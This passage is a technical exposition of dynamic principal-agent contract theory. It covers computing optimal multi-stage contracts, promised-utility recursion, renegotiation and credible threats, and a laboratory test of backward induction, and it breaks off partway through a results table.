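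Canceling is efficient only when the opportunity is worth more than the project's full expected value of 10. The principal cancels once the opportunity is worth 8.05, because it compares the opportunity with what is left after paying the agent. A legal minimum fee of 3.70 would correct this and raise total welfare from 7.81 to 7.88. Bozzoli and Pommey prove that contracts without a fee always lead to too much cancellation. They see this as a reason to ban at-will termination, and the reason doesn't depend on fairness or on the agent's dislike of risk.

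They also find the opposite error, in which the principal sets a high fee on a weak project and continues it too often. A minimum fee can't correct this error. In this example, the error would happen only if the project's expected value fell below 8.05. If the reward for success shrinks, the principal stops paying for effort when the expected value is about 8.10, just before it reaches 8.05.

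## How does the principal compute the best contract, in two stages and in many?

The student's job is small enough to solve by hand, because a single payment for success leads the student to only three different plans. With more outcomes and more intermediate states, the principal needs a general method. The usual one follows Grossman and Hart in first finding the cheapest contract that induces each plan, then picking the plan that leaves the principal the most.

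### The cheapest contract for one plan

Suppose the principal wants a particular action profile, with initial action i* and final action j*ₛ at each state s. Finding the cheapest standard contract for it is a linear program, which means minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns under conditions that are also weighted sums. Computers solve such problems quickly. The unknowns here are the payments t(m), and the principal minimizes the expected payment

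Σₛ F(i*,s) × Σₘ P(s,j*ₛ,m) × t(m)

under these conditions:

- For every state s and every other final action j: Σₘ P(s,j*ₛ,m) × t(m) − c(s,j*ₛ) ≥ Σₘ P(s,j,m) × t(m) − c(s,j).
- For every other initial action i: Σₛ F(i*,s) × U(s) − c(i*) ≥ Σₛ F(i,s) × U(s) − c(i).
- No payment is negative.

The continuation value U(s) is the largest of several totals. The conditions on the final actions make the planned action the best one at s, so the program can use that action's total as U(s) instead of a maximum, which is not a weighted sum.

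Backward induction keeps the program small. Zhang and Fang count (N₂ − 1) × S conditions for the final actions and N₁ − 1 for the initial one, plus one for each of the M payments. With 5 initial actions (N₁), 5 final actions (N₂) and 10 states (S), that makes 44 conditions on the agent's choices. Comparing the agent's plan directly with every other plan would take 48,828,124.

For the plan "work, then coast whatever the result", the teacher minimizes 0.91*t*, and the conditions reduce to the two thresholds found earlier. The student works early only if *t* is at least 20/9, and coasts after a fail only if *t* is at most 20/7. The teacher therefore sets *t* = 20/9.

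Five of the student's eight programs have no solution. Four are for plans that include work after a pass, which costs 1 and has no effect. The fifth is for coasting at first and working after a fail. Dütting and colleagues give the general test, due to Hermalin and Katz: a principal can induce an action unless some mix of the other actions produces the same odds of each outcome at a lower cost. Coasting and then working succeeds 80 percent of the time and costs 2. A student who follows "work, then coast" 86 percent of the time and otherwise coasts throughout has the same chance of success at an average cost of 1.56.

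Intermediate transfers add S unknowns to the same program, and these appear only in the conditions on the initial action. They can also make more plans possible. For example, paying 20/7 for success and a bonus of 4/7 for *failing* the presentation gets the student to coast and then work, though the teacher earns only 1.14. With termination, the principal has to solve a separate program for each list of states at which the project might end.

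### Why the search over plans is hard

Backward induction makes each action profile quick to check, but the principal still has to repeat the program for all N₁ × N₂ˢ of them. At a thousand programs a second, the example with 10 states would take about 14 hours, and one with 20 states about 15,000 years.

The principal can avoid this search if the only outcomes are success and failure. The contract is then a single number, and in the 10-state example the agent adopts at most 205 different plans as that number rises. The problem becomes difficult when the number of outcomes grows along with the number of states.

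In that general case, Zhang and Fang prove that finding the best standard contract is APX-hard. This means that, for some fixed percentage, no fast method can always get within that percentage of the best profit unless P = NP. If P = NP, many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly would have fast solutions. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

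Their proof uses a known result about agents of unknown type. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) defines a type as the agent's costs and the probability that each action leads to each outcome. The principal sees the outcome but neither the type nor the action, and offers everyone the same contract. In a two-stage job with only one initial action, chance alone determines the intermediate state. The state determines the costs and outcome probabilities of the final actions, just as a type does, and a standard contract offers the same payments in every state. A teacher whose student passes the presentation by luck with probability 0.6 faces the same problem as a teacher who hires a strong student with probability 0.6 and a weak one otherwise.

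So the problem is hard even without any choice in the first stage, because the same payments have to apply in every state. If the principal could set separate payments for each state, this luck-only job would split into S one-stage problems with N₂ programs each. With 10 states and 5 final actions, that is 50 programs instead of 9,765,625.

Restricting the types can also make the best contract easier to compute. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) looks for efficient algorithms when a type is one number, the agent's cost per unit of effort. In a two-stage job, each final action would then have the same outcome odds in every state, and only the scale of the costs would differ.

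### Why the principal can't just work backwards

Even with separate payments for each state, the problem isn't easy once the agent has a real initial choice. Suppose the teacher can set different payments after a pass and after a fail, and tries to work backwards as the student does. After a fail, paying 20/7 for success gets the student to work and earns the teacher 1.71, while paying nothing earns 0.50. The teacher picks 20/7, which leaves the student a rent of 2/7. A pass must be worth 2 more to the student than a fail, so the teacher now has to pay 2 + 2/7 for a pass. The teacher's overall profit is 2.61.

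A teacher who commits to paying nothing after a fail earns 2.75. The teacher gives up 1.21 after a fail, which happens one time in ten, but saves 2/7 after every pass. The best payment after a fail therefore depends on how it affects the student's earlier effort, which a teacher looking only at the second stage would miss. Whether the teacher would stick to this plan after a fail is a question about renegotiation.

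With more stages, the best payment can also depend on how the agent reached the current state. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action at each step and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and that action. The contract specifies a payment for each possible next state.

If payments depend only on the current step and state, the agent works backwards as before.

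*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such a memoryless contract is not the best one. In a version with the same numbers, a museum hires an archivist to scan a collection and then index it. Good scans cost the archivist 1/4 and are worth 1 to the museum, while bad scans cost nothing and are worth nothing. The indexing job is the same either way. Careful indexing costs 1/2 and always produces a usable index, worth 2. Quick indexing costs 1/8 and produces a usable index half the time. The archivist can also do nothing.

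To get careful indexing, the museum has to pay 3/4 for a usable index, because at any lower payment the archivist prefers the quick method. This leaves the archivist a rent of 1/4.

| Contract | Pay for good scans | Pay for an index after good scans | Pay for an index after bad scans | Museum's profit | Archivist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| With memory | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

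The museum has to leave the rent of 1/4 anyway. By offering it only after good scans, the museum uses the same money to pay for the scanning.

The best memoryless contract is simpler to write down but harder to find. Bollini and colleagues prove that getting within some fixed percentage of it is NP-hard. Their proof builds a job from a network. The agent starts at a link and can travel to either of its ends at a cost of 1/4, which is worthwhile if the payments there leave enough rent. Choosing where to pay more then amounts to finding a small set of points that touches every link, which is the vertex cover problem and is known to be hard. As with the standard contract, the difficulty is that one set of payments must serve agents who arrived in different ways.

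### Replacing the history with one number

A contract that depends on the whole history can become very large. With 10 states, there are ten billion possible histories of length 10. The principal therefore needs a summary of the history, and economists found one in the 1980s.

Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, study an agent who works for the same principal forever. They show that the principal can forget everything about the past except one number, *w*, the total utility that the agent currently expects from the rest of the relationship. This is the agent's promised utility. Each period, the principal chooses an effort *a* to ask for, a wage I(w,y) for each output y and a new promise U(w,y) for each output. These choices must keep the old promise:

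*w* = E[φ(I(w,y)) + β × U(w,y)] − ψ(*a*),

where φ is the agent's utility from money, ψ is the cost of effort and β is the discount factor, the weight on next period's utility. They must also make *a* the agent's best choice. The principal's value is then

V(*w*) = max E[y − I(w,y) + β × V(U(w,y))].

The agent in this model dislikes risk, so the principal spreads a reward for good output between a higher wage today and a higher promise. At the best contract, a little more utility costs the principal the same either way:

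1/φ′(I(w,y)) = −V′(U(w,y)).

This is Rogerson's equation in another form, since −V′ equals the expected value of 1/φ′ in the next period.

After the scanning, the museum needs to remember only how much it has promised the archivist from the indexing, not the history that led to that promise.

| Promise to the archivist | Pay for a usable index | Archivist's choice | Museum's profit from the index |
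|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | quick | 0.875 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | careful | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | careful | 1.00 |

The museum promises 1/4 after good scans and 0 after bad ones. A larger promise can raise the museum's profit, as going from 0 to 1/4 does by making careful indexing possible. For a promise of 1/8, the museum does best by tossing a coin between the contracts in the top two rows, which earns 1.06 on average, compared with 0.75 for the best single contract.

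Bollini and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that builds a table of the most the principal can still earn for every step, state and promise. The algorithm fills in the table from the last step to the first, so the principal works backwards after all, over pairs of a state and a promise. For each entry, the principal must keep the current promise on average, and the payments and next promises must make the recommended action the agent's best choice.

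Promises can take any value, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. Rounding may let the agent gain a small amount ε by ignoring a recommendation. To fix this, the principal moves each payment a fraction √ε of the way towards the reward, the same adjustment that protects a one-stage principal from a slightly careless agent. Over H steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step, the resulting contract earns at most (H + 1) × √ε less than the best contract, however the agent breaks ties.

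The running time is polynomial, but guaranteeing a small loss can still take a lot of computation. For three steps and payments of at most 1, guaranteeing a loss below 0.04 takes a grid of about a million promises for each state and step. This is a worst-case bound, so a coarser grid may be enough for a particular problem.

Later work also uses promised values in other problems. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) studies a leader and a follower who each decide when to stop a game, and writes the leader's value as a function of the state and the follower's promised value. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) starts from a method that tracks weights on the agents' constraints instead of promises. With a finite set of actions, that method also needs a utility promise to recover the best policy.

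In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) consider a wider class of games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They prove that improving the leader's policy one state at a time can fail, even when the leader correctly calculates the follower's long-term gains. One example is the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each either taking the larger share of a growing pot or letting the game continue. Backward induction ends the game at once, with 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower, while another path gives them 2 and 4. Their solution also works step by step, but over a richer state that covers every way the follower might have responded so far. This state takes more memory than a single promise, so the algorithm discards any response that is worse for both players than another that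 leads to the same odds over states.

### A principal who chooses again at every state

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) avoids promises by assuming that the principal offers a new contract at every state and always chooses the one that is best from there on. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is a best response to the other's in every situation that could arise. This rules out threats that the principal would not want to carry out, which can lower its profit. The museum would earn 2 instead of 2.25, because it would offer 3/4 for an index even after bad scans.

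The principal can work backwards over states alone. The method starts with any contracts, finds the agent's best response, then finds the principal's best contracts against that response, and repeats. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this takes at most T + 1 rounds for a job with T steps, because each round settles at least one more step, starting with the last.

The student's job has two steps, so three rounds are enough. Suppose the teacher starts by paying nothing, so the student expects nothing after a fail. In the first round, the teacher offers 2 for a pass and 20/7 for success after a fail. The student now expects 2/7 after a fail and would no longer work early for 2, so the teacher raises the payment for a pass to 2.29 in the second round and changes nothing in the third.

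For larger problems, the principal and the agent can learn their plans by trial and error. The main experiment uses the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. Each player gets a reward of 1 for a coin of their own color and 0.2 for a coin of the other color, so selfish players take coins that are worth more to the other player. The principal tries to maximize the players' total reward while paying them as little as possible.

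The trained principal matched the total reward of fully cooperative players while paying out just over 30 percent of it. New players trained from scratch against the same payments earned a total close to that level and followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 percent of states. Paying players a fixed share of the reward, on the same budget, did much worse. The principal could see the players' actions, so this experiment tests the learning method and the targeting of payments but not how the method handles hidden actions. The experiments with hidden actions used small random decision trees, where the principal came within 1 to 2 percent of the best profit.

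*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) extends the learning approach to several agents with hidden types. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) shows that a lack of commitment can simplify a contract. When its model leaves out the effects of learning, a principal who can't commit offers the agent the same share in every period.

### An agent who tries one thing after another

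In all these models, the principal sees the state between steps. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) studies a job in which only the agent sees it. A data scientist, for example, may try several methods, look at each result and submit only the best. The client pays for the submitted result, and the data scientist bears the cost of every attempt.

The agent's problem is the same as Pandora's Box, a search problem that Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s, so the agent doesn't have to work backwards over every set of methods already tried. Each method gets a reservation value, the payment in hand at which trying the method would just break even. The agent tries methods in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best payment so far is at least the next method's reservation value.

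Suppose success pays *t*. Method A costs 1 and works half the time, so its reservation value is *t* − 2. Method B costs 2 and works 80 percent of the time, so its reservation value is *t* − 2.5. The agent tries A first if *t* is at least 2, then tries B if A fails and *t* is at least 2.5.

Using these values, Ezra and colleagues find the best fixed-share contract in polynomial time. They can do the same for contracts of any form if the number of outcomes is fixed. The contracts that make the agent indifferent between two choices form a flat surface in the space of contracts. When the number of outcomes is fixed, these surfaces divide the space into polynomially many regions, and the best contract is at a corner of one of them. The same reasoning works for the two-stage standard contract, so finding that contract is hard only when the number of outcomes can grow.

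This assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. If they rely on the same data, the failure of one is evidence about the others, and a separate reservation value for each method no longer describes the best search. Ezra and colleagues prove that it is then NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best contract, even when the only outcomes are success and failure. *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (2026) extends the model to agents who submit a set of results, with rules about which results can go together.

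## What if the principal can go back on a promise or a threat?

Most of the contracts so far work only if the principal keeps to the terms announced at the start. The teacher who ends the project after every failed presentation earns 2.70 because the student works hard to avoid failing. But a student who works hard still fails one time in ten, and the teacher then has to decide whether to end the project as threatened.

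At that point, the teacher gets 0 from ending the project and 0.3 from letting the student carry on for the promised payment of 2. The student also prefers to carry on, because a one-in-ten chance of 2 is better than nothing.

A student who foresees this treats a fail as worth 0.2 instead of 0. Early work then raises the student's expected payoff by 0.9 × (2 − 0.2) = 1.62, which is less than its cost of 1.8. So the student coasts and fails for certain, and the teacher earns 0.3 instead of 2.7.

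### New terms after a fail

After a fail, the teacher can do better than 0.3 by offering new terms. The best offer is again 20/7 for success, which gets the student to work and is worth 1.71 to the teacher and 0.29 to the student. Economists call it renegotiation when the parties replace old terms with new ones because both gain. The prospect of renegotiation hurts the teacher before the student has failed, because it makes failing more attractive to the student.

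The same thing happens to contracts without termination. The best pay-halfway contract pays 2 for a pass and nothing for success, so a student who fails has no reason to work. After a fail, the teacher would rather pay 20/7 for success so that the student works. The student then compares a pass worth 2 with a fail worth 0.29 and coasts from the start. In the worker example, the employer would respond to a "bad" evaluation by offering 8 for success, which gives the worker 0.80.

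| Example | Contract | Profit if the terms are final | Profit if the parties can renegotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | standard, 2.22 for success | 2.53 | 1.71 |
| Student | pay-halfway, 2 for a pass | 2.75 | 1.71 |
| Student | ends at "fail", 2 for success | 2.70 | 1.71 |
| Student | any of the three, with a pass worth 2.29 | – | 2.61 |
| Worker | standard, 8 for success | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Worker | pay-halfway, 8.08 for "well" | 1.91 | 1.20 |
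| Worker | ends at "bad", 8.08 for success | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The teacher can plan for the renegotiation by paying about 2.29 for a pass, as in the previous section, and earn 2.61. That is 0.14 less than the best pay-halfway contract earns when the teacher can't change it. But a teacher who can write only standard contracts is better off without commitment. The 2.61 is 0.08 more than the best standard contract earns with commitment, because renegotiation lets the payment for success depend on the intermediate state, which a standard contract doesn't allow.

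To get early work, the employer would have to make "well" worth 8.88 to the worker, which would leave a profit of 1.12. The employer earns more by giving up on early work, so the whole gain from the threat disappears.

A threat to end the project is credible if the principal has a better option than continuing. If the teacher can hand a failed student's program to an assistant, ending the project is better when the assistant's work is worth at least 1.71. Zhang and Fang introduce the worker example with an employer who reassigns the task after a bad evaluation, but in their model the employer gets nothing after termination. The employer would carry out the threat if reassigning the task were worth at least 1.20.

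### Two periods linked only by pay

In the student example, failure damages the project, so it is natural for the terms to change afterwards. In *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* (Ohlendorf and Schmitz, 2011), the agent does the same kind of job twice, and success in the first period has no effect on the odds of success in the second. The principal still wants the second period's terms to depend on the first period's result.

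Both parties are risk neutral and the agent has no money, so payments can't be negative. In each period the agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, at a cost c(e). Each success is worth R to the principal. In a single period, an agent who gets *t* for success chooses the effort at which the marginal cost equals the payment, c′(e) = *t*. The principal's profit P(e) and the agent's rent A(e) are then

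P(e) = e × (R − c′(e)) and A(e) = e × c′(e) − c(e).

For example, if c(e) = e²/2 and R = 1, the agent's effort equals the payment, the principal's profit is e × (1 − e) and the agent's rent is e²/2. The principal's best payment is 0.5, which gives the principal 0.25 and the agent 0.125. Two separate such contracts earn the principal 0.50 in total.

A long-term contract can set a bonus t₁ for success in the first period and two payments for success in the second, one that applies after a first success and one that applies after a first failure. The agent works backwards. In the second period it chooses the effort e₂ at which c′(e₂) equals the payment that now applies. This gives each first result y a continuation payoff a(y), which is the bonus, if any, plus the rent A(e₂) that follows. (In the recursive contracts of the previous section, this is the agent's promised utility.) In the first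 period, the agent chooses the effort at which

c′(e₁) = a(success) − a(failure).

So the principal can encourage early effort by making the second period better after a success or worse after a failure.

| | Two separate contracts | Best long-term contract |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in period 1 | 0.5 | 0.634 |
| Bonus for success in period 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Payment for success in period 2, after a success | 0.5 | 1 |
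| Payment for success in period 2, after a failure | 0.5 | 0.268 |
| Effort in period 2, after a success / failure | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.268 |
| Principal's profit | 0.50 | 0.598 |
| Agent's gain | 0.25 | 0.237 |

The higher payment after a success is the agent's reward. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the agent's rent by 0.375, from 0.125 to 0.5. This costs the principal only the 0.25 of second-period profit, because the agent also works harder. A cash bonus worth as much to the agent would cost the principal 0.375. Once the payment reaches 1, the agent's effort is already efficient, so any further reward has to come as cash, which is why the contract also includes a bonus of 0.17.

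The lower payment after a failure punishes the agent, reducing the agent's payoff by 0.089 and the principal's by 0.054. If the principal instead pays 0.5 in the second period after either a success or a failure, the agent gets a rent of 0.125 regardless of the first outcome, so the rent gives no incentive for early effort. The museum in the earlier example made a similar improvement when it offered the archivist's rent only after good scans.

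Someone who watched many such pairs would see that those who succeeded once usually succeed again, and those who failed usually fail again. The observer might conclude that some agents are better than others, or that success builds momentum. Ohlendorf and Schmitz call this pattern a "hot hand" effect, and in their model it comes entirely from the contract.

### Why the carrot survives and the stick doesn't

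Suppose the agent has failed in the first period and the payment for the second is now 0.268. If the principal raises it to 0.5, its profit rises from 0.196 to 0.25 and the agent's rent rises from 0.036 to 0.125. Both gain, so they renegotiate.

After a success, the principal would like to cut the payment from 1 to 0.5, since it earns nothing in the second period at a payment of 1. But the agent refuses because it would lose 0.375. The contract gives the agent a right to the promised reward, and neither party has an interest in enforcing the threatened punishment.

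Ohlendorf and Schmitz therefore look for the best renegotiation-proof contract, meaning one that the parties can never change in a way that benefits both. The principal loses nothing by offering such a contract from the outset, since the contract can include whatever terms renegotiation would have produced. The parties' later bargaining power also doesn't matter. In the illustration, the best such contract pays 0.5 after a failure and earns the principal 0.566, which is less than 0.598 but more than the 0.50 from separate contracts.

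The loss grows when continuing costs money. Suppose the principal has to invest 0.2 to start the second period. If the principal can commit, its best plan is to stop after a failure. After a success, it pays a bonus of 0.15, invests 0.2 and promises the agent the whole second return. The agent's first effort is 0.65, and the principal earns 0.65 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.2) = 0.4225.

Without commitment, the principal won't stop after a failure, because it can continue with a payment of 0.5 and earn 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Continuing gives the agent a rent of 0.125, so the agent's first effort drops to 0.56, even though the principal raises the bonus a little. The principal's expected profit is about 0.366, which is 0.056 less than if it could commit to stopping.

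If continuing costs at least 0.25, the principal cannot gain from another period after a failure, so the threat to stop is credible.

| Cost of continuing | Profit with commitment | Profit with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.598 | 0.566 |
| 0.10 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 0.20 | 0.423 | 0.366 |
| 0.24 | 0.397 | 0.326 |
| 0.25 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| 0.30 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

A principal that can't commit earns more when continuing costs 0.30 than when it costs 0.24. It could therefore gain by making its own second period more expensive, as long as it couldn't reverse the increase later.

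In this illustration the principal either always continues after a failure or never does. With other cost functions, the best contract with commitment may have the principal continue with a probability between zero and one. If the principal must invest to continue but wants to leave the agent only a small rent, always continuing may induce too little effort to cover the investment. Continuing less often, with a higher payment and more effort, can give the agent the same average rent and the principal a higher profit.

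### A project that is too good to finance

A higher return from each success makes the principal more tempted to continue, so the project with the higher return can be the worse choice at the start. We can see this by keeping the continuation cost at 0.2 and varying the return.

| Return from a success | Gain from continuing after a failure | First effort with renegotiation | Profit with renegotiation | Profit with commitment |
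|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.54 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.253 | 0.305 |
| 0.94 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.297 | 0.349 |

At a return of 0.89, the principal would lose a little by continuing after a failure, so the agent believes the threat to stop. At 0.90, the principal would gain 0.0025 by continuing, so the agent no longer believes the threat. The principal's profit falls from 0.295 to 0.253, and the return has to rise to about 0.94 before the principal is as well off as it was at 0.89. With commitment, a higher return is always better for the principal, since it could offer the same contract and keep the extra return.

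In the paper's example, continuing costs 0.12. A project that returns 0.68 per success earns about 0.157, while one that returns 0.70 earns about 0.147. If starting the project also cost 0.15, the principal would finance the worse project and refuse the better one, even though everyone knows which is better. Similarly, a principal may turn down an "overqualified" agent, because an agent who produces more is harder to dismiss after a failure.

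Ohlendorf and Schmitz contrast this with the literature on soft budget constraints, in which a lender keeps refinancing projects it wishes it had never funded. In Dewatripont and Maskin's 1995 model of that problem, the lender funds bad projects only because it can't recognize them in advance. In Ohlendorf and Schmitz's model, the principal knowingly picks the worse project because doing so makes the threat to stop believable.

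The result depends on a narrow range of returns and on the cost of replacing the agent. Ohlendorf and Schmitz assume that a new agent would need too much training to be worth hiring halfway through. If a replacement were cheap, the principal could dismiss the first agent after a failure and still collect the second period's profit, so it would have no reason to prefer a bad project. The principal's profit drops sharply only because the agent knows the exact return. If the agent were unsure whether the return was 0.89 or 0.90, it would be unsure whether to believe the threat, and the principal's profit would change more gradually.

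A threat to stop early can also be credible without a special cost. In the long project that Bonatti and colleagues study, the best contract sometimes ends the project early and is still renegotiation-proof. The principal's value equals the value of the project in its current condition minus the value of what the principal owes the agent. That debt doesn't change how the parties run the project, so a larger debt always leaves the principal worse off, and no change of terms can help both. Because effort is hidden, the principal still gives up on a struggling project sooner than it would if it could see the agent's effort, and the agent works less hard throughout.

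### Another reason for memory

Rogerson's two-period contract also has memory, but for a different reason. Rogerson's agent dislikes risk, so spreading a reward for good work over two wages is cheaper than paying it all at once. Ohlendorf and Schmitz's agent doesn't care how its pay is spread. Their contract has memory because the principal can't fine the agent and has to leave it a rent, and the principal can place that rent where it encourages early work.

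Removing limited liability eliminates only one of the two kinds of memory. With c(e) = e²/2 and R = 1, a risk-neutral agent who could pay in advance would buy each period's project for 0.5. The principal would earn 1.0 in total from the two separate sales and would have no use for memory. Memory remains in Rogerson's model because the agent still wants a smooth income.

Rogerson's contract needs a different sort of control over the agent. Georgiadis shows that the agent would like to save part of its first wage, which the model rules out. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility, so an extra unit of money is worth 1/*w* to someone earning *w*. Under Rogerson's equation, the first wage then equals the average of the possible second wages. If the first wage is 100 and the second will be 150 or 50 with equal odds, an extra unit is worth 0.010 now and 0.013 on average in the second period, so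 the agent would gain by saving. The principal prevents this because an agent with savings cares less about the next wage and is harder to motivate.

If the agent is risk-averse, the parties may renegotiate even when the agent acts only once. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) let them renegotiate after the agent has acted but before the result is known. By then risky pay can no longer affect effort, so the principal can profitably offer safe pay instead. An agent who expects this has no reason to work hard. Fudenberg and Tirole find that the principal can't get high effort with certainty. The agent randomizes over effort levels, and the contract offers a menu, with safe pay for an agent who did little and risky pay for one who worked hard. A risk-neutral agent won't accept lower expected pay in return for insurance, so Ohlendorf and Schmitz's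 principal renegotiates only because the agent has another action to take.

### When short-term contracts are enough

If the parties will renegotiate anyway, they might not need a long-term contract. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, prove that short-term contracts the parties can renegotiate do as well as a long-term contract if three conditions hold:

- limits on payments are not too tight
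- the parties' objectives conflict
- neither party knows anything relevant that the other doesn't when they sign a new contract

*Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships* (Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1990) similarly finds that, when the agent dislikes risk, a series of short-term contracts can often match a long-term one if the contracts can also control how much the agent saves.

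The third condition holds in the basic two-stage model because, although only the student knows how hard they worked, past effort no longer affects what happens next. Limited liability breaks the other two. The agent can't pay for a good position in the second period, and when pay after a failure is very low, the parties' interests don't conflict, since raising it from 0.268 to 0.5 helps both. This causes the gap between 0.50 and 0.598 in the two-period illustration.

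Commitment can also have value for a reason unrelated to limits on pay. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* studies an agent who looks for a breakthrough and has to decide when to open up new approaches. Both parties want the breakthrough soon but disagree about how to search. A principal who can commit offers the agent a share of the reward that shrinks over time, which puts the agent under time pressure. In Rogerson's model and in Ohlendorf and Schmitz's, the principal instead uses commitment to push rewards into the future.

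### Breaking a promise

Renegotiation needs both parties to agree, so it can remove a threat but not a promise. A principal may also refuse to pay. Once the student has passed the presentation, the program succeeds without further work, and a selfish teacher has no reason to pay the bonus of 2 unless someone can enforce it.

Most contract theory assumes that a court will enforce the promises and threats in a contract. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, find this assumption consistent but unsatisfactory, because it treats every term as either free or impossible to enforce and predicts contracts far more complicated than real ones. They favor models that include realistic penalties for breach and the damage to a party's reputation.

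In an extension of *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (2026), a principal pays a counterparty partly in advance and partly according to a later signal, and with some probability it escapes the later payment. The higher that probability, the more the best contract pays in advance and the less the later payment depends on the signal. The later payment is meant to separate counterparties with different private information, and it does this less well if the principal may never make it. In the student example, the risk that the teacher won't pay has the same effect as the risk that the course is cancelled. The teacher must promise a larger payment for success, but a bonus handed over on the day of the presentation doesn't need to rise.

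The agent may not know how reliable the principal is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this with a borrower as the principal and an investor as the agent. The borrower offers an interest rate *r*, and the investor chooses how much to invest, *i*, at a cost of *i* + *i*²/2. The investment brings the borrower 2*i*. The borrower then either repays *i* + *ri* or defaults, in which case a court gives the investor the borrower's assets, worth θ.

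An investor who expects repayment invests *i* = *r*, and the borrower earns *r* − *r*². The borrower would like to offer a rate of 0.5 and earn 0.25, but it would then owe 0.75 and default if its assets were worth less. If the investor knows that the assets are worth only 0.1, the best credible rate is about 0.092, and the borrower earns 0.083.

Now suppose that 80 percent of borrowers are strong, with assets of 0.75, and the rest are weak, with assets of 0.1, and that the investor can't tell them apart. A strong borrower can't earn 0.25 just by offering 0.5, because a weak one would make the same offer and default. One possible outcome is that both offer 0.5 and the investor, allowing for defaults, invests 0.2. A strong borrower repays and earns 0.10, while a weak one defaults and earns 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.30.

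Li argues that this outcome can't last. If a borrower offers 0.19 instead and the investor believes the borrower is strong, the investor invests 0.19. A strong borrower then earns 0.154, which is more than before, while a weak one earns 0.28, which is less. No other belief would lead the investor to invest more, so only a strong borrower has a reason to make this offer. An investor who sees it should therefore conclude that the borrower is strong, and strong borrowers will abandon the shared offer.

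This reasoning rules out every outcome except one in which every borrower offers the rate a weak borrower would offer if the investor knew it was weak. Everyone earns 0.083, however rare weak borrowers are. Li proves this for a general class of contracts, including one in which a government agency buys a service and faces a penalty if it doesn't pay the supplier. Every agency then contracts as if it faced the mildest penalty that any agency might face.

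The conclusion depends heavily on how the agent interprets an unexpected offer. Li uses the Intuitive Criterion, a standard rule for such cases. If one type of principal would lose from making the offer whatever the agent believed, and another type could gain, the agent shouldn't attribute the offer to the first type. Without the rule, the shared offer of 0.5 is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both kinds of borrower and for the investor, who expects 0.04 instead of 0.004. Earlier studies of long relationships found that a principal's private information about its commitment does affect the contract. Li suggests the difference comes from the repeated dealings in those studies or from how they choose among equilibria.

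If Li is right about one-off contracts, the way to make promises more credible is to raise the lowest penalty for non-payment. This improves the terms for every agency, including those that already faced harsh penalties. A harsher penalty for one agency changes nothing if suppliers can't verify it. Li applies the same reasoning to credit ratings, where every borrower in a rating band gets the terms that suit the weakest one.

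## Do people choose as backward induction predicts?

The contracts so far depend on the agent valuing its later choices correctly and picking its first action accordingly. Nieken and Schmitz (2012) tested whether people do this in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory: A laboratory experiment*, using 358 students at the University of Cologne and a small version of the two-period model by Ohlendorf and Schmitz.

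A computer matched the students into 179 anonymous pairs of one principal and one agent. Each pair played once, so nobody could build a reputation. In each of two periods, the agent could work at a cost of 20 taler (the laboratory's currency, worth a seventh of a euro) and succeed for certain, or shirk at no cost and have a 50% chance of success. Each success brought the principal 70 taler, and the two periods were linked only through pay.

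The principal chose from eight binding contracts, which the agent could not refuse. Four paid a bonus of 25, 30, 35 or 40 for each success. The other four paid a single bonus of 50, 60, 70 or 80, and only if both periods ended in success.

### The predictions

With a bonus of *x* for each success, working gives the agent *x* − 20 in a period and coasting gives *x*/2, so the agent works if *x* is at least 40. The principal then earns 140 − 80 = 60, compared with 45 from offering 25 to an agent who coasts.

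With a both-or-nothing bonus, the agent reasons backwards. After a failure it has nothing left to win, so it coasts and U(failure) = 0. After a success, working gives *x* − 20 and coasting gives *x*/2, so the agent works at all four bonuses and U(success) = *x* − 20. In the first period, working gives *x* − 40 and coasting gives (*x* − 20)/2, so the agent works if *x* is at least 60. At *x* = 60, the principal earns 140 − 60 = 80.

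The both-or-nothing bonus costs the principal less because the prospect of a rent in the second period also motivates effort in the first, as it did for the museum's archivist. The agent gains 20 in total instead of 40. The contract also survives renegotiation because, after a failure, the principal would have to pay 40 to get effort and would earn 30, which is less than the 35 it expects if the agent makes no effort and is paid nothing.

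### What the students did

| Bonus | Offers | Agents who worked in period 1 | Worked after a success | Worked after a failure | Predicted profit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per success | 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 8 | 45 | 51.00 |
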